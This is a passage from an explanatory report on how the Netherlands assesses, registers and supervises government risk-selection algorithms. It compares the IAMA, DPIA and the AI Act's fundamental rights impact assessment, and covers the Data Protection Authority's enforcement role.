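For the other study, the auditors examined 37 register entries from ten organisations. The administrative fields were almost always in order, but most of the substantive ones did not follow the publication standard. Organisations listed almost only advantages under "considerations". An outsider could not understand a third of the entries. The field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of all entries, about 25 of the 37.

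An organisation that leaves the field empty may still have done an assessment. It may have left it out because it contained confidential information or was embarrassing, or because nobody thought to add it. A simple algorithm may not have needed one. A completed field is also weak evidence that human rights were properly assessed, since it may refer only to a DPIA, and six of the ten IAMAs that Blijden and colleagues graded had serious gaps.

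When the field is empty, someone who consults the register cannot tell whether the organisation assessed the algorithm. This falls short of the publication the House requested in 2022 and of Van Huffelen's promise to the Senate in 2023. The 37 entries are a small share of the register, so the proportion may differ elsewhere, particularly in municipalities.

Other algorithms are never registered. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two of them called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm, so the auditors advised the ministry to issue clear guidelines. They also proposed adding a decision tree to the framework, showing organisations which requirements apply to their type of algorithm at each stage.

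The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, for example, has used an algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, most of them identified by the algorithm. But in May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws. Colleagues who investigate abuse could also access advisers' notes of their conversations with parents. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency report based on an article in de Volkskrant, stated that Dienst Toeslagen was still using the algorithm and had not registered it.

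### Amnesty's call for a ban

In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling, which went further than its earlier demand for a compulsory and binding test. The government replied that such tools are valuable if the safeguards work.

Both sides can cite the benefits agency's algorithm. It found most of the parents who went on to accept help, so a ban broad enough to cover it would lose a real benefit. But what those parents told their advisers could have reached fraud investigators, even though the agency had designed the scheme to help parents.

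A ban would also rule out tools that pass a careful assessment, perhaps including the invented municipality's version without the interpreter characteristic. Its advantage is that, unlike the government's position, it does not depend on the quality of the assessments. Public bodies are supposed to find the safeguards in the Algorithm Framework, but the auditors found that it focuses on AI and covers automated risk selection less.

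## Who checks government algorithms, and what will European law require?

A public body does not break the law by skipping an IAMA or leaving its Algorithm Register entry incomplete, so no supervisor can penalise it for either. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) supervises government algorithms, but it can intervene only if a body breaks another rule, usually one in the GDPR.

The cabinet originally planned a supervisor with more powers. In its letter of 7 October 2022, the Ministerie van BZK announced an algorithm supervisor and reserved €1 million for it in 2023, rising to €3.6 million in 2026. The supervisor could start in 2023 with tasks that needed no statutory powers, but parliament would have to pass a law to give it any. The cabinet also promised the AP an extra €4 million in 2023, €6 million in 2024 and €8 million a year from 2025 for its ordinary privacy work.

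Through its directorate for the coordination of algorithm supervision (DCA), the AP has also been the coordinating supervisor since 2023 for algorithms and AI that endanger fundamental rights, according to the letter of 9 September 2025 (Ministerie van BZK).

### What coordination achieves

The DCA looks for risks across sectors, reports on them periodically and prepares guidance with other supervisors. In *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, advised on how to organise supervision of the AI Act. They wanted supervisors to sort out the act's complexity among themselves instead of leaving it to the organisations they supervise.

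In its fourth periodic report, of February 2025, the AP welcomed the Algorithm Framework and the register but found that registration was going too slowly to give an adequate view of the riskier applications. The AP could not make registration compulsory itself. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025) replied on 21 August that it was exploring whether to do so. Less than three weeks later, Van Marum told the House that the time was not yet right for a statutory duty.

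In March 2023, Leijten proposed that the government organise and equip the AP to supervise how algorithms work, how they are used and what they contain. The House rejected her motion on 4 April, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023). All four coalition parties voted against it, including D66, whose member Dekker-Abdulaziz had co-written the 2022 motion.

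On the same day, the House adopted another of Leijten's motions, which asked the government to let the supervisor examine law enforcement algorithms even if publishing them would harm investigations. D66 and the ChristenUnie supported this one, so they did not object to a supervisor examining algorithms. They may have objected to the cost of the broader motion or thought the new DCA was enough, but the voting record does not include reasons.

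The €3.6 million planned for 2026 is about 6 per cent of the AP's total budget for that year. Monterie (2026), in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*, reported that the total will fall by €3.1 million to €56.8 million in 2027. The European duty to assess high-risk AI systems begins that same year.

### What the AP can enforce

A government body that skips a compulsory DPIA breaches the GDPR, unlike one that skips an IAMA. The AP can then order the body to comply, prohibit it from processing the data or fine it. The AP can also investigate what an algorithm does with personal data, regardless of which assessments the body has done.

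It is not always obvious when a DPIA is compulsory. In a 2019 decision, the AP listed situations that require one, and in 2026 it consulted the public on a draft list of exemptions. Privacy First (2026), a civil society organisation, objected that putting the exemptions in a separate decision would make the rules harder to look up and that both documents contain unexplained terms.

In November 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP, 2025) warned the Tax Administration that it might ban a system that the tax office wanted to keep using until mid-2028, despite risks such as unlawful access by employees. The AP will investigate around the end of 2026 whether new safeguards have reduced the risks enough. If they have not, it considers a ban from 1 December 2027 "a real option". This shows that the AP has substantial powers over public bodies, but may give them years to solve a problem.

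The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights oversees compliance with equal treatment law, which also applies to algorithms. According to the Interior Ministry, both the Institute and the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) have acted on risk selection in recent years. Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom called for more enforcement by the AP in their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026), a letter to its new chair, Geert Potjewijd, which also mentioned the government's regular use of experimental profiling algorithms.

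### The AP's conditions for risk selection

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal consequences for people or otherwise affect them significantly. Dutch law makes an exception for automated decisions that involve no profiling. But it was unclear whether the ban also covered risk selection, after which an official still makes the decision.

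According to a project plan by the Belastingdienst, the Dutch Tax Administration, the state's lawyer interpreted the ban broadly in March 2024. The AP gave its own advice on 10 October 2024. It concluded that risk selection is not a fully automated decision if it only determines which files an official will handle. In that case, no specific legislation is necessary, provided that the organisation meets five conditions:

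- It investigates possible discrimination beforehand and prevents it.
- It tests for discrimination periodically.
- Any legal consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention.
- The selection has no other significant effects on the person.
- The person can know about the risk selection if a decision follows.

The letter of 12 June 2026 (Ministerie van BZK) compares these conditions with what public service organisations told researchers. An employee always handled a selected file before any decision, and the organisations did not store or share the selections. Some had started testing for bias, but this was not yet routine. The organisations did not mention in their decisions that risk selection had played a part, although several were working on this.

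The organisations did best on human intervention and worst on informing people, but the study was small and the favourable answers came from the organisations themselves. They were also still unsure what counts as an "other significant effect", or even when a selection is a risk selection.

The advice addresses some of the same issues as an IAMA, and it carries more weight because the AP can enforce the GDPR rules behind it. Progress has still been slow. Ten months after the advice, the AP urgently asked the Tax Administration for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 and other rules (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The Tax Administration submitted the plan on the deadline of 1 December 2025 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026), so it was still planning the tests more than a year after the advice.

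### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the AI Act will make the European assessment, the FRIA, compulsory for public bodies and for private organisations that provide public services, such as health care or public transport. It will also be compulsory for organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

The systems concerned are those in Annex III of the act, a list of sensitive uses that includes education, recruitment, law enforcement and access to essential public benefits. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are on the list but exempt from the FRIA.

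The organisation must do the FRIA before it first uses the system. As Blijden and colleagues set out, the assessment has six required elements:

- the processes in which the organisation will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information from the system's provider;
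- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a complaints procedure.

An organisation can rely on an earlier FRIA in similar cases, but must update the information when circumstances change.

The IAMA includes a test of suitability and necessity and a weighing of interests, but none of the FRIA's six elements requires either. A public body could therefore complete a FRIA by describing the risks and its response to them, without considering a less intrusive option.

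The FRIA also involves an outside body, since the organisation must notify the supervisor of the results using a European template. The supervisor does not have to approve the results, but it will at least know that the system exists and what risks the organisation sees. A completed IAMA can supply many of the answers, but the organisation will still have to submit the template.

Article 27 does not require publication of the assessment. Other provisions of the AI Act require public authorities to register their use of these systems in an EU database, with a summary of the FRIA's findings. For law enforcement, migration and border control, this registration goes into a non-public part of the database. The 2022 motion went further than requiring a summary, asking for the assessment itself to be published where possible.

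### Why the duty starts in December 2027

The duty was due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, about a week before the duty would have started. According to ICTRecht's *AI in the public sector*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products.

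The EU gave two main reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervision and for checking systems before sale. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards are mainly for providers, and a municipality does not need them to consider who a system might harm. But a FRIA must also take into account information from the provider, and would be harder to do well if providers did not yet have to supply that information. The second reason certainly applied to the Netherlands, which had not finished its own arrangements.

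The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets an organisation refer to its DPIA in the FRIA or copy the relevant parts into it. The European Commission's AI Office must provide a questionnaire that allows for this. This further weakens the argument that a compulsory human rights assessment would duplicate the DPIA.

Another change allows organisations that use an AI system to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They may not pass the sensitive data on, and must delete them after correcting the bias. This answers part of the question public bodies had asked the Interior Ministry about testing for bias, but only for AI systems.

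### Preparations in the Netherlands

In August 2026, the AP advised organisations to practise the assessment before the duty starts and find out which of their systems will need one, according to Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026). The AP published an explanation and opened a national pilot, with registration until 21 September. Monterie reported that participants can try out the European template and get feedback from the AP on their approach.

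Feedback from the future supervisor could tell teams more than general guidance can about when an answer is good enough.

In August 2026 the AP was still only the intended supervisor of most high-risk AI systems. A Dutch implementing law has to give it that role. The cabinet was preparing the law in August 2025 and said then that the supervisors would examine whether they could carry out their new tasks and at what cost. No adopted law had been found by 5 December 2026.

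The AP already has a smaller role under the AI Act, as one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights. The implementing law also matters for sanctions, because the AI Act lets each member state decide how far supervisors may fine public bodies. Until the Netherlands decides, it is unclear what a ministry or municipality would risk by skipping a FRIA.

### Four regimes compared

| | Bodies covered | Algorithms covered | Timing | Publication | Who enforces |
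|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 motion | Public bodies, as generally understood | All that evaluate people or decide about them | Before use | The assessment, where possible | Not specified |
| The 2022 agreement among ministries | Ministries | High-risk algorithms in ICT projects | As part of the project | Not specified | No outside body; the ministry's own CIO gives an opinion if there are human rights risks |
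| DPIA | Public and private organisations | Any that process personal data with a high risk to people | Before processing | No general duty | AP |
| FRIA | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | High-risk AI systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Summary in an EU database, for public authorities | Supervisor under the AI Act, for most systems probably the AP |

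Suppose a ministry wants a self-learning system to advise officials on who qualifies for an income support scheme. Annex III lists this use, and all four regimes cover it. The motion would require an IAMA, and the ministries' agreement calls for an IAMA or a similar instrument if the system is part of an ICT project. The ministry would almost certainly need a DPIA because the system profiles applicants. It would also have to do a FRIA, report the results and register a summary.

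However, if the ministry introduces the system in spring 2027, it does not have to do a FRIA first. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use into line with its rules. The IAMA would then be the only one of these assessments to cover the full range of human rights before the system affects anyone, and the ministry could replace it with a "similar instrument".

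Suppose the invented municipality replaces its self-learning tool with rules written by its employees. A household gets two points for each change of address in the past year and one for each late form. Officials then check the 400 files with the most points.

The motion would also require an IAMA for this tool, because it evaluates people. The agreement among ministries does not apply to municipalities. Article 27 probably does not cover the tool either, because the AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. That boundary is not always clear, and the European Commission's guidelines on the definition are not binding. Even a self-learning version might fall outside Article 27, because Annex III covers assessing whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and choosing whose file to check arguably comes before that.

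The municipality would still very likely need a DPIA, and the AP's conditions for risk selection would still apply, because they do not depend on whether a tool is self-learning. It would have to check beforehand whether the points for address changes single out, for example, refugees who move between temporary homes. It could not suspend payments as soon as the tool selected a household, because the selection itself would then have a significant effect. If an official later reduced the benefit, the household would have to be able to find out that risk selection had played a part.

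But the municipality would not have to send a human rights assessment to a supervisor or publish a summary. The tool might also be harder to test than an AI system, because the new European permission to use sensitive data does not cover it.
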